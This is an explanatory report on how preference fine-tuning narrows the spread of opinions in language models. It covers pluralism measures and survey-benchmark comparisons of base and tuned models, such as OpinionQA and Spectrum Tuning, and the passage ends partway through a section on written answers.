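# How preference fine-tuning narrows the range of opinions in language models

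## How a model comes to have a range of opinions, and how the range is measured

A language model is a program that, given the beginning of a text, assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers first train the model only to predict text from an enormous body of writing, which produces a base model. To turn the base model into an assistant, they train it further, first on example answers and then on judgments about which of two answers is better. Training on these judgments is called preference fine-tuning, and nearly every chatbot in public use has gone through it.

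The further training makes a model more helpful and usually safer. It also tends to change how the model answers questions that divide people. When a researcher asks a base model such a question many times, the answers spread over several positions. A tuned model (a base model after either kind of further training, or both) more often returns to one position and gives it with high confidence. The causes of this narrowing are still in dispute. The people who judge the answers may lean one way, the score that developers fit to their judgments may hide disagreement among them, or optimizing against that score may turn a slight majority into near-unanimity. It is also unclear how much of the range a tuned model has permanently lost. Discussing these questions requires a definition of a model's range of opinions and a way to measure it.

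### One question, four answers

Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2026) asked 1,010 people in Greece whether having an abortion is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. Of these, 32% called it acceptable, 31% unacceptable and 27% not a moral issue, while 10% volunteered that it depends on the situation. These four shares form a probability distribution, giving the chance that a randomly chosen respondent holds each position.

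Each respondent gave one answer, but a single language model can give any of the four, each with some probability. If a researcher writes out the question, letters the options A to D, and ends the prompt with "Answer:", the model assigns a probability to each letter as the next token (a word or fragment of a word, the unit in which models process text). Those four probabilities are the model's distribution over answers. In this respect a model resembles a population more than a person, whether or not it can hold opinions.

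Free-form answers must also be grouped by meaning, since "abortion is wrong" and "I consider it immoral" are different strings that express one position. The probability of a position is the sum of the probabilities of all the wordings that express it. Nobody can list every wording, so researchers estimate the sum by sampling. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each question and used a second model to sort free-text answers by meaning. The share of answers in each group approximates the probability of that position.

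### Why next-word prediction reproduces proportions

During training the model assigns probabilities to the next token of a real text, and incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. The average of this penalty over the training text is the cross-entropy loss, and training adjusts the model to lower it. Suppose the training text contains the abortion question many times in the same setting, and that answers A, B, C and D follow it in 40, 30, 20 and 10% of cases. If q(y) is the share of answer y in the text and p(y) the model's probability for it, the average penalty is

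L(p) = −Σ q(y) log₂ p(y)

This quantity is lowest when p equals q, so the best strategy is to reproduce the proportions. A model that matches them averages 1.85 bits per question. A model that puts 97% on A and 1% on each of the others does better when A follows, but it incurs 6.64 bits in the other 60% of cases, so it averages 4.00 bits per question.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) rests part of its case on this property of cross-entropy, with two provisos: a model trained on the same text more than once may memorize it, and the surrounding text may hint at the answer. The second proviso matters a good deal for opinions, because moral questions usually appear in settings that favor some answers, such as a sermon, a party manifesto or a quarrel on a forum. The model learns how often each answer occurs in a given setting. If a base model puts nearly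 all its probability on "morally unacceptable" after three paragraphs of a devout magazine, it is predicting well, and its range of opinions has not narrowed.

Nakkiran and colleagues give a reason to expect real base models to come close to this ideal. If a model were systematically overconfident, say giving 70% to its leading answer on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time, then scaling that probability down a little would lower the loss. Training on cross-entropy should already have made such a simple correction. They tested the idea in more than 650 experiments on models of half a billion to 72 billion parameters, and base models that answered directly, without first writing out their reasoning, were well calibrated in nearly all of them. The argument applies to any training on cross-entropy, including supervised fine-tuning, but not to RLHF or DPO.

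The test questions, however, were trivia and mathematics, with right answers. Calibration is averaged over many such questions, so a model can be well calibrated on average and still have the proportions wrong on each question. The mechanism depends on which answers the text contains, not on whether they are true, so it is reasonable to extend it to opinions. But this is an inference from the theory, and the experiments do not establish it.

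### Whose proportions

Even a model that predicted its training text perfectly would reproduce only the proportions of opinions in that text, which is not a representative sample of any public. Most developers draw on Common Crawl, a monthly collection of web pages. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, describe how the Common Crawl crawler works outward from a list of addresses that contributors first supplied in 2008. The resulting collection favors wikis, news sites and blogs, and leans heavily toward English. A small, active minority of users writes most of what is on the web, and educated people in rich Western democracies are over-represented in that minority. Someone who posts about abortion every day contributes to the proportions hundreds of times, while someone with a firm view who never posts about it contributes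 nothing.

Developers then filter the pages, which shifts the proportions again. Many filters keep pages that resemble Wikipedia, books or newswire. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) argues that such a filter involves a value judgment about which text deserves inclusion, though developers often treat it as a neutral cleaning step. Ziems and colleagues add that these filters tend to keep text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. *AboutMe* (2024) tested ten filters on websites whose owners describe themselves, and found that filters of this kind removed the pages of people in different occupations at different rates. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examines C4, a widely used web corpus whose makers used a cruder method, dropping every page that contained a word from a blocklist. The blocklist was more likely to remove pages associated with Black and Hispanic authors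 and pages that mention sexual orientation, including legislative discussions of same-sex marriage.

The proportions of political views that remain in the training data seem to carry over into the models. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified the political content of the datasets behind several open models. All the datasets leaned left, and their stances correlated strongly with those of the models, in most cases already at the base stage. This correlation is what we would expect from the cross-entropy argument, though it does not prove that the data caused the models' stances. There is therefore no reason to expect a base model's spread of answers to match the poll figures for Greece (32/31/27/10) or for any other country.

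### From base model to assistant

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers continue training the model with the same cross-entropy loss as before, but on a small set of prompts and assistant-style answers instead of web text. For some of these sets, people write every answer by hand. Developers build others by putting existing test questions into templates, and a growing number come from other models. A Stanford group, for example, trained its Alpaca model on text generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

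*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure for reward modeling, which turns human judgments into scores. The SFT model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater marks the better one. Asked to suggest a drink, for example, the model might propose coffee in one answer and tea in the other. Developers use many such pairs to fit a reward model, which gives each answer y to a prompt x a single score r(x, y). Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores determines how often raters prefer one answer to the other. If the gap is zero, they choose each answer half the time, and if it is one, they choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. Developers fit the reward model by choosing the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

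Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model against those scores. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left alone, this process can drift toward odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a charge for moving away from a reference model, normally the SFT model. If π is the model in training and π_ref the reference, the quantity to maximize is

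average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over answers that π itself produces. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over those same answers of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The weight β sets the price, and a larger β holds the model closer to where it started.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs but fits no separate reward model. For each pair it compares how far the probability of the preferred answer has risen, relative to the reference model, with how far that of the rejected answer has risen. With y⁺ for the preferred and y⁻ for the rejected answer, the loss is

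−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training lowers the loss by widening the difference in favor of the preferred answer. DPO needs less computation than RLHF, which explains much of its popularity, although Xiao and colleagues cite several studies in which it aligned models less well.

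### Two meanings of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues named two different properties that one may want in a model answering contested questions, and their terms are now in general use. A model has the first, distributional pluralism, with respect to a population if it is as likely to give each answer as that population is. If asked the abortion question a thousand times, a model that matched Greece would call abortion acceptable about 320 times and unacceptable about 310. A model that stands in for survey respondents should have this property.

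Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Here the window contains every reasonable answer to a question, where an answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive though inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A model is Overton-pluralistic if it sets out the whole window, usually within one response. Frequencies play no part. (Sorensen and colleagues define a third property, steerable pluralism, which concerns whether a model can faithfully take up a perspective on request.)

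A model can have Overton pluralism without distributional pluralism, and vice versa. A model that answers every request about abortion with the same paragraph, fairly describing all four positions, has perfect Overton pluralism, but its answers have no spread because they never vary. A model that asserts one position each time, in exactly the Greek proportions, has perfect distributional pluralism, but each answer gives the user only one of the four positions. A test that forces the model to pick a letter can detect only distributional pluralism, so it will rate the first model as badly as one that always asserts the same position.

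Both properties have drawbacks. A model that matches a population repeats that population's harmful views at their natural rate, and someone has to choose the population. The choice matters because groups can differ widely. Among the Greek Christians in Pew's sample, 28% called abortion acceptable and 34% unacceptable, while among Greeks with no religion the figures were 60% and 1%. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, construct a case in which 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size favor an option. A model asked to speak for each group reverses the two figures, yet its average over both groups matches the public exactly. Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable, and if they choose carelessly, fringe claims are given the same weight as the others.

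Wu and Bodhwani propose two ratios for the Overton kind. Coverage is the share of the reasonable positions that the model's response includes. Validity is the share of the positions in the response that are reasonable. If there are four reasonable positions, and a response presents three of them along with two unreasonable ones, coverage is 3/4 and validity is 3/5. If coverage were the only measure, a model could raise its score by listing more views.

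### Narrowing, shift and the measures

A model's distribution over answers can narrow, meaning that probability concentrates on fewer positions than before, or shift, meaning that probability moves from one position to another. A shift can happen with or without narrowing. The term "bias" can obscure the difference between a model that has become more left-wing and one whose opinions have become less varied. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) makes the same distinction for political tests, between a model's central position and the range of views it will express.

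Entropy measures the spread of a single distribution P:

H(P) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

With four options, entropy ranges from 0 bits, when one answer has all the probability, to 2 bits, when all four are equally likely. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives a more intuitive figure, the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy.

Total variation distance compares two distributions, P and Q:

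TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution of answers into another. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen–Shannon divergence also runs from 0 to 1. Comparing P and Q with their average keeps it finite, whereas KL taken directly between P and Q becomes infinite if Q gives zero probability to an answer that P allows. Some papers, including that of Sorensen and colleagues, report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance.

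The following invented example applies the measures to one question. Options A to D are ordered by their popularity with the public, and the last three columns compare each row with the public.

| Who answers | A / B / C / D (%) | Entropy (bits) | Total variation | JS divergence | JS distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 40 / 30 / 20 / 10 | 1.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base model | 30 / 25 / 25 / 20 | 1.99 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
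| Tuned model | 97 / 1 / 1 / 1 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Reversed model | 10 / 20 / 30 / 40 | 1.85 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Tuned toward D | 1 / 1 / 1 / 97 | 0.24 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The base model's answers are spread a little more evenly than the public's, as were those of the base models that Sorensen and colleagues tested on survey questions. Tuning reduces the spread from the equivalent of almost four equally likely answers to about 1.2. The reversed model has the same entropy as the public but lies 0.40 away from it, so it has shifted relative to the public without narrowing. The two tuned models have narrowed equally, but the one tuned toward D has also moved to the least popular answer. Both entropy and distance are needed, since entropy does not distinguish the two tuned models, and distance alone does not show whether a model is far from the public because it has narrowed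 or because it has shifted.

The distance is the square root of the divergence, so the two should not be compared directly. In the table, the reversed model's divergence and the base model's distance are both 0.15. A reader who compared one paper's divergence with another's distance would wrongly conclude that the two models resemble the public equally well. The base of the logarithm also changes the results. The public's entropy is 1.85 with base-2 logarithms but 1.28 with natural logarithms.

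A model can score a small distance without knowing what the public thinks. In this example, someone who knew nothing about the public and gave every option 25% would be only 0.20 away from the public's distribution, while someone who knew the most popular answer and gave only that would be 0.60 away. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, computed both baselines on real survey and book-preference data and found average distances of about 0.36 for the uniform guess and 0.71 for the majority answer. Spreading probability evenly therefore brings a model closer to a divided public. To see whether this explained their own results, Sorensen and colleagues shuffled each model's probabilities among the options, which keeps the entropy the same but removes any information about which answer is popular. The shuffled distributions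 were generally further from the human ones, so some of the resemblance came from the models' knowledge of which answers are popular, though Sorensen and colleagues call for further work before anyone relies on it.

A small distance can also hide the loss of a minority opinion. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, respondents divide 70/20/10 and the model's answers divide 70/30/0. Total variation is only 0.10, but a position that one person in ten holds has disappeared. Low entropy is not a fault where people agree. In Indonesia, 93% of Pew's respondents called abortion morally unacceptable. That distribution has an entropy of about 0.46 bits, so a model that represented Indonesians faithfully would be nearly as concentrated as the tuned model in the table.

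### Reading the distribution out of a model

The measures require a model's distribution over the answer options, which is hard to obtain because base models often continue a survey question with something other than a letter. In an experiment in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), the raw probabilities of the options summed to almost nothing. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the public's shares, and the public's shares sum to one, so it stayed at about 0.5 whatever the model's leanings. The usual remedy is to rescale the option probabilities so that they sum to one. Sorensen and colleagues also placed a few answered sample questions before the real one to get the model to reply with a letter, and averaged over five prompts with randomly chosen sample answers so that no letter had an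 advantage.

Sampling can also misstate a model's range of opinions. An answer with a probability of 1% has a 61% chance of never appearing in 50 draws. In the benchmark of Meister and colleagues, 30 draws from the true human distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average through chance alone. Sampling at a low temperature also produces narrowing that training did not cause. The temperature setting raises each option's probability to a power before rescaling. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so 40/30/20/10 becomes roughly 53/30/13/3.

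A third method is to ask the model to state the percentages. Meister and colleagues compared the methods by telling models how often a biased coin comes up heads. The probabilities that the models assigned to "heads" and "tails" as the next token were far from the true rates. The models came much closer when they wrote out a sequence of 30 flips or stated the percentages. The three methods measure different quantities, so a finding from one may not hold for the others.

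Narrowing has to be measured from some starting point. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) uses the base model, because it can be given the same prompts as the tuned model under the same conditions. Base models also produce irrelevant text, which inflates their apparent diversity, so the researchers compared only the climate solutions that each answer named. They argue that measuring from the base model should understate the loss relative to the views people hold, because the base model already compresses a filtered version of human knowledge. That is plausible for open-ended writing, but it can fail on multiple-choice questions. In the table above, the base model's answers are spread more evenly than the public's, so the tuned model's entropy is 1.74 bits below the base model's but only 1.60 bits below the public's.

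## Survey evidence: base and tuned models compared with the public

Opinion polls can be used to test for narrowing because they provide questions on divisive subjects, a fixed list of answers, and the share of people who chose each answer. Since 2023, researchers have put thousands of these questions to language models. In nearly every comparison, tuned models spread their answers less widely than base models do, and their answers usually differ more from the public's. The loss of spread is the more reliable finding. Closeness to the public is harder to interpret, because a model can come close to a divided public simply by spreading its answers evenly.

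### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. The polls cover topics including guns, privacy, health and politics, and Pew's data include the answers of 60 demographic groups. The researchers put the same questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, with no instruction about whom to represent. They took the probability of each answer letter as the next token, treated the "Refused" option separately, and rescaled the other probabilities to sum to one.

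Most poll answers lie on a scale, but total variation ignores their order. Suppose every respondent says "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" and a model that always answers "not at all" both have a total variation of 1 from the public, although the first is nearly right. Santurkar and colleagues instead used the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the probability that has to move by the number of steps it moves. They divided this distance by its largest possible value and subtracted the result from 1, so that a perfect match scores 1. On a four-point scale, the model that answers "a fair amount" scores 0.67 and the one that answers "not at all" scores 0.

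Most of the tuned models matched Americans' opinions less well than the base models did. The match with political moderates was 0.792 for OpenAI's base model davinci and 0.705 for its tuned model text-davinci-003. The match fell for all five ideological groups, from 0.772 to 0.661 among the very conservative and from 0.768 to 0.711 among the very liberal. A leftward shift alone should have improved the match with liberals. A model matches every group less well when its answers concentrate on one option, and text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rate above 99%. The smaller drop among liberals suggests that the answers also shifted to the left as they narrowed.

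Between AI21's j1-grande and its tuned successor, by contrast, the match with conservatives fell by 0.020 and the match with liberals rose by 0.002, which looks like a small shift with hardly any narrowing. Neither pair is a clean before-and-after comparison, because the vendors did not fully disclose how they trained the models.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, with answers for each country. They tested one Anthropic model, which the company had tuned with RLHF and Constitutional AI, a method that uses a written list of principles to guide training. Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance.

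On some questions the model's answers were far more concentrated than any public's. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, it gave a strong economy a probability of 1.35%, though 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of people in Turkey and 83.08% of Russians chose it. Asked about sex between unmarried adults, it gave 0.8% to "morally unacceptable", which about 31% of both Americans and Russians chose. When asked how someone from Russia would answer, its distribution changed but was still lopsided, with 73.9% on "morally unacceptable" and 0.5% on "morally acceptable", which 42.1% of Russians chose.

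Durmus and colleagues found a narrow range of opinions but tested no base model, so their results don't show that tuning caused it. They varied the amount of RLHF and found no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled, but a model's answers can become less varied while still most resembling opinions from the same countries.

### Base and tuned versions side by side

In 2024, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues directly compared several base models with their tuned counterparts on 741 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon distance between each model's answers and Americans' answers, the same distance after randomly shuffling the model's probabilities among the options, and the average entropy. Arrows point from the base model's value to the tuned model's.

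| Models | Distance from US answers | Distance after shuffling | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Alpaca | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.45 → 0.50 | 1.38 → 1.15 |
| LLaMA → Tulu | 0.38 → 0.52 | 0.45 → 0.62 | 1.38 → 0.67 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.66 | 1.20 → 0.61 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.67 | 1.19 → 0.51 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.45 → 0.61 | 1.40 → 0.81 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.59 | 1.24 → 0.76 |

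Every tuned model is further from American opinion than its base model. Tuning increases Gemma 7B's distance from American answers from 0.36 to 0.52. Japanese and American answers are 0.26 apart, half the tuned Gemma's distance. Comparisons with Japanese and German answers showed the same pattern.

The American public's answers have an average entropy of 0.99. All the base models have higher entropy than that, and all the tuned models except Alpaca have lower, so in most pairs the base model's answers are more spread out than the public's and the tuned model's are more concentrated. Alpaca and Tulu were both made from LLaMA by supervised fine-tuning alone, yet distance from the public rose by 0.14 for Tulu and only 0.03 for Alpaca. Supervised fine-tuning can evidently narrow a model too, and the choice of training examples seems to matter a good deal.

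GPT-3 narrowed about as much as Gemma did but moved only 0.02 further from Americans. On a second test, a personality inventory of 120 statements, its distance from the human answers fell from 0.60 to 0.44, while all the other pairs moved away. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues advise caution about the GPT-3 results because OpenAI had withdrawn the original models and does not disclose how the two they used, davinci-002 and GPT-3.5-turbo, are related. Entropy helps explain the exception. GPT-3's entropy on the inventory rose from 0.82 to 0.90, compared with 1.23 for people, so the only pair that moved toward the public was also the only one that did not narrow on that test.

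In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on newer models while developing a way to widen a model's range. They used seven datasets, most of which recorded people's answers. Each prompt described the setting and asked one question, without sample answers. The figures below are Jensen–Shannon divergences, not distances, and are again listed with the base model first and the tuned model second.

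| Dataset | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | 0.094 → 0.270 | 0.088 → 0.274 | 0.108 → 0.163 |
| Political statements, UK residents | 0.147 → 0.436 | 0.127 → 0.434 | 0.155 → 0.242 |
| Personality inventory | 0.126 → 0.347 | 0.093 → 0.405 | 0.087 → 0.131 |
| Book preferences | 0.063 → 0.328 | 0.088 → 0.344 | 0.061 → 0.247 |
| Film reviews | 0.032 → 0.134 | 0.028 → 0.122 | 0.035 → 0.086 |
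| Number-guessing game | 0.049 → 0.138 | 0.043 → 0.131 | 0.060 → 0.094 |
| Random draws from an urn | 0.071 → 0.185 | 0.059 → 0.198 | 0.124 → 0.086 |

The divergence rose in 20 of the 21 comparisons, all except Llama on the urn. Gemma and Qwen got worse even on the urn, which is not a matter of opinion, so their loss extends beyond contested subjects. Tuning harmed Llama least on every dataset, so the effect of tuning varies between developers' models. Taking square roots of the GlobalOpinionQA figures gives Gemma 3 12B roughly 0.31 before tuning and 0.52 after, similar to the older Gemma 7B. The conversion is rough because the prompts and question samples differ and the root of an average is not the average of the roots.

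This comparison requires access to the base model, which many commercial developers do not release. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open models, and the pairs of base and tuned models compared here date from 2025 or earlier.

### Do base models know the public, or are they only flat?

In the previous section's invented example, a uniform guess was closer to the public than the tuned model was, at a distance of 0.20 compared with 0.57. The Wasserstein score in OpinionQA, where higher means closer, has the same problem. If the four options in that example formed a scale, a uniform guess would score 0.83 and the tuned model 0.69. Davinci's score of 0.792 with moderates is therefore weak evidence that it had learned anything about them. Ada, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, had the highest score with that group, 0.822.

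A uniform guess, scored alongside the models, would show how much of a base model's success is due to flatness. Santurkar and colleagues compared the models' scores with those of demographic groups instead, and the main comparison in *Spectrum Tuning* also lacks a uniform guess. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) made this baseline central to *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They asked 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. To remove any preference for particular answer letters, they asked each question with the answers in many different orders and averaged the results.

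After this correction, the base models' answers were almost uniform whatever the question. Americans split nearly evenly when asked their sex, while most answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. The base models' entropy was close to the maximum on both questions. The tuned models' entropy varied more between questions, but every model's answers were still closer on average to a uniform distribution than to the census. GPT-4 resembled the census most, and even its answers were closer to the census on only 6 of the 25 questions.

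These are questions of fact about a respondent, such as sex or health insurance, and don't apply to a model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the opinion surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. How well a model matched a group depended largely on how evenly that group's answers were spread. Santurkar and colleagues had found base models closest to people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. Among income, ideological and religious groups, these are the ones whose answers are nearest to uniform. The answers of people over 65 and widowed people, whom the models represented poorly, are the furthest from uniform among age and marital status groups.

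Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, built the uniform guess into their score. They combined 20 datasets of survey answers, moral dilemmas, economic choices and other human responses, and told each model which group it should stand for. The score is

S = 100 · (1 − TV(public, model) / TV(public, uniform))

with the denominator averaged over each dataset. A perfect match scores 100 and a uniform guess averages 0. The best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9. Gemma 3 12B scored 7.7 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.1. These are two of the base models that did so well against their tuned versions in *Spectrum Tuning*, and on this broader set of questions they barely beat a guess that requires no knowledge.

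The shuffled distances in the first table, which reflect only the shape of each distribution, support the same conclusion. For Gemma 7B, the gap between the base and tuned models is 0.16 with the real probabilities (0.36 against 0.52) and 0.16 after shuffling (0.45 against 0.61). In the other five pairs, the gap after shuffling is at least as large as the real one. Shuffling increases the base models' distance from Americans, but it increases the tuned models' distance by at least as much. Flatness alone can therefore account for the base models' advantage.

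In SimBench, Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions and sorted the questions by normalized entropy, which is the entropy of the human answers divided by its maximum possible value. Where people largely agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and reached zero at a normalized entropy of about 0.8. On the most divided questions, tuning lowered the score. By this pattern, tuning should help on the abortion question in Pew's survey in Indonesia, where normalized entropy is about 0.23, and hurt in Greece, where it is 0.95.

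SimBench's scoring of individual questions would produce much of this pattern by itself. Because the denominator is an average over the dataset, a uniform guess scores close to 100 on a question that divides people evenly and below 0 on one where they agree. A base model with nearly uniform answers will do the same, whatever it has learned about public opinion. Hu and colleagues also read base models' answers from token probabilities but asked tuned models to state percentages, so the comparison mixes the effects of tuning and method. It does establish that tuned models understate division on the most divided questions, even when asked directly for percentages.

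### What a choice of letter can show

All these studies also depend on the multiple-choice format, to which models respond differently from people. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how often a model picks the option labeled A when each answer is rotated through that position. With two options, a model that responds only to content picks A half the time. All 43 models departed substantially from this standard, and the smaller ones almost always chose the same letter. Reversing the two answers to the question about sex could change GPT-2's responses from mostly male to mostly female.

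Averaging over answer orders removes this bias, but it may also explain much of a conflict between two studies. After averaging, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that tuned models had higher entropy than the human populations on every survey they used, whereas Sorensen, Moore and colleagues found most tuned models well below the American public. Suppose a model puts 95% on the letter A regardless of which of two answers it labels. The entropy is only 0.29 bits in each order, but averaging the two orders gives an even split, with an entropy of 1 bit. High entropy after averaging can therefore come from a model that splits its probability evenly in each order or from one that strongly favors the same letter in both. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues averaged over different sample answers, not different orders, so their low entropies probably partly reflect a preference for particular letters.

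The bias toward A does not explain why tuned models are narrower than base models, since it was about equally strong in both. When answers were averaged over option orders, the base models were near maximum entropy on every question, but the tuned models fell below it on some, so tuning had concentrated their answers by content as well as by letter. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the options permuted and with other prompt templates, and report that their results held.

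A second weakness is that the format forces a choice. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested chose "depends on the situation" for the question about unmarried sex, then added that as an AI system it does not make moral judgments. Counting only the chosen letter records this as a position, even though the full answer includes a refusal to take one. Removing the refusal option can have a similar effect. If a tuned model puts 90% on "Refused" and 8%, 1% and 1% on three opinions, rescaling turns the last three figures into 80%, 10% and 10%, so a model that nearly always abstains appears to hold a firm view.

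Even when a model doesn't refuse, the probability it assigns to an answer letter may not predict what it would write. Wang and colleagues (2024), cited by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, found that models' multiple-choice answers do not consistently reflect their free-form answers. This matters most for tuned models, since people normally use them for their written answers.

Base models, by contrast, may not answer at all. In *Spectrum Tuning*, they put only about half their probability on valid options, and the researchers rescaled that half to sum to one. Rescaling assumes that the missing half would have divided the same way. If it did not, an option that appears to have 40% could have anything from 20% to 70%. The share of probability on valid options depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Hu and colleagues instructed models to give only one of the options and ended the prompt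 with an open bracket, even a base model with half a billion parameters put as much as 98% on valid answers.

In the invented example, the base model's answers divide 30/25/25/20. Suppose those shares describe only half its probability, and the missing half all belongs to the leading answer, which would reduce the spread the most. The distribution becomes 65/12.5/12.5/10, and its entropy falls from 1.99 bits to 1.49, still well above the tuned model's 0.24. Invalid answers can therefore make a base model's distance from the public unreliable, but they are unlikely to account for a drop in entropy as large as the one between the base and tuned models.

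### The narrowing that remains

These objections make it untenable to claim that base models represent the public well, but the claim that tuning narrows a model's answers still holds. It rests on a comparison of two versions of the same model, so neither version has to represent the public accurately. It also doesn't assume that a model ought to match a public. OpinionQA's prompts never ask the model to speak for Americans, and Santurkar and colleagues warn against treating a perfect match as the goal.

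When Hu and colleagues read tuned models' answers from their token probabilities, many scored far below zero, meaning that a uniform guess would have been closer to the human answers. The same models did much better when they stated percentages, which suggests that they can describe a range of views that their own answer choices don't reproduce. In the data of Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, four of the six tuned models, all but Alpaca and GPT-3, are further from Americans than their base models are after shuffling.

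Overconfidence accounted for only part of the gap between a tuned model and the public in an experiment from *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*. The experiment used OpinionQA and Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small tuned model, with no base version for comparison. The average Wasserstein distance from the public was 0.22. Using one temperature for all questions, chosen to fit the human data, reduced it to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question separately, which requires already having the poll results, reduced it to 0.11. Temperature changes how concentrated a distribution is but not which option ranks first, so the remaining distance must come largely from a wrong ranking of the answers or wrong proportions among them.

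The best evidence that a base model's spread can be more than flatness comes from a different task in *Spectrum Tuning*. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues showed models up to 21 of one person's answers to the World Values Survey and had them predict that person's next answer. The base version of Gemma 3 12B was right 42.1% of the time and the tuned version 40.4%; chance on a four-option question would be 25%. The researchers also compared the models' probabilities with how often the predictions were right. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for the base model and 22.3 for the tuned one. Qwen3 14B showed nearly the same contrast, while for Llama 3.1 8B the gap grew only from 1.2 points to 2.4. Tuning barely reduced Gemma's and Qwen's ability to pick the likeliest answer, but the tuned versions gave their predictions far too high a probability.

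## Written answers: fewer views, or more views in each answer

Surveys that make a model pick a letter cannot detect Overton pluralism, in which a single answer presents several views. The most serious challenge to the claim that tuning loses opinions starts from this limitation. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that tuning removes unhelpful text and gathers what a base model spreads over several answers into one longer answer. If they are right, the model trades distributional pluralism for Overton pluralism, and its readers lose little of value.

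### How variety can fall while coverage rises

Suppose there are four reasonable positions, A to D, on whether a city should close its center to cars. A researcher samples five answers from a base model. Two argue for A, one for B and one for C, and the fifth is a string of unrelated headlines. The table compares this model with three possible tuned versions, each giving the same answer five times. Coverage is the share of the four positions that appear in the five answers.

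| Model | Five answers | Entropy (bits) | Average coverage of one answer | Coverage of all five together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A / A / B / C / off topic | 1.92 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Tuned, explains A, B and C | the same each time | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Tuned, explains A and B | the same each time | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tuned, argues for A | the same each time | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Every tuned version has lost all its variety and raised the average coverage of a single answer. Coverage rises even in the version that only argues for A, because its answers are never off topic. Only the last column shows whether tuning combined the base model's views in one answer, by explaining A, B and C, or dropped some, for example by explaining A and B but not C. Comparing a tuned model with the base model would not reveal that D is missing, because the base model never gave it either.

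The effect on one reader can differ from the effect on a whole audience. If a thousand people each ask the base model once, most read only one view, but the group as a whole reads about A, B and C. If they ask the tuned model that explains A and B, each person reads about both views, but nobody reads about C.

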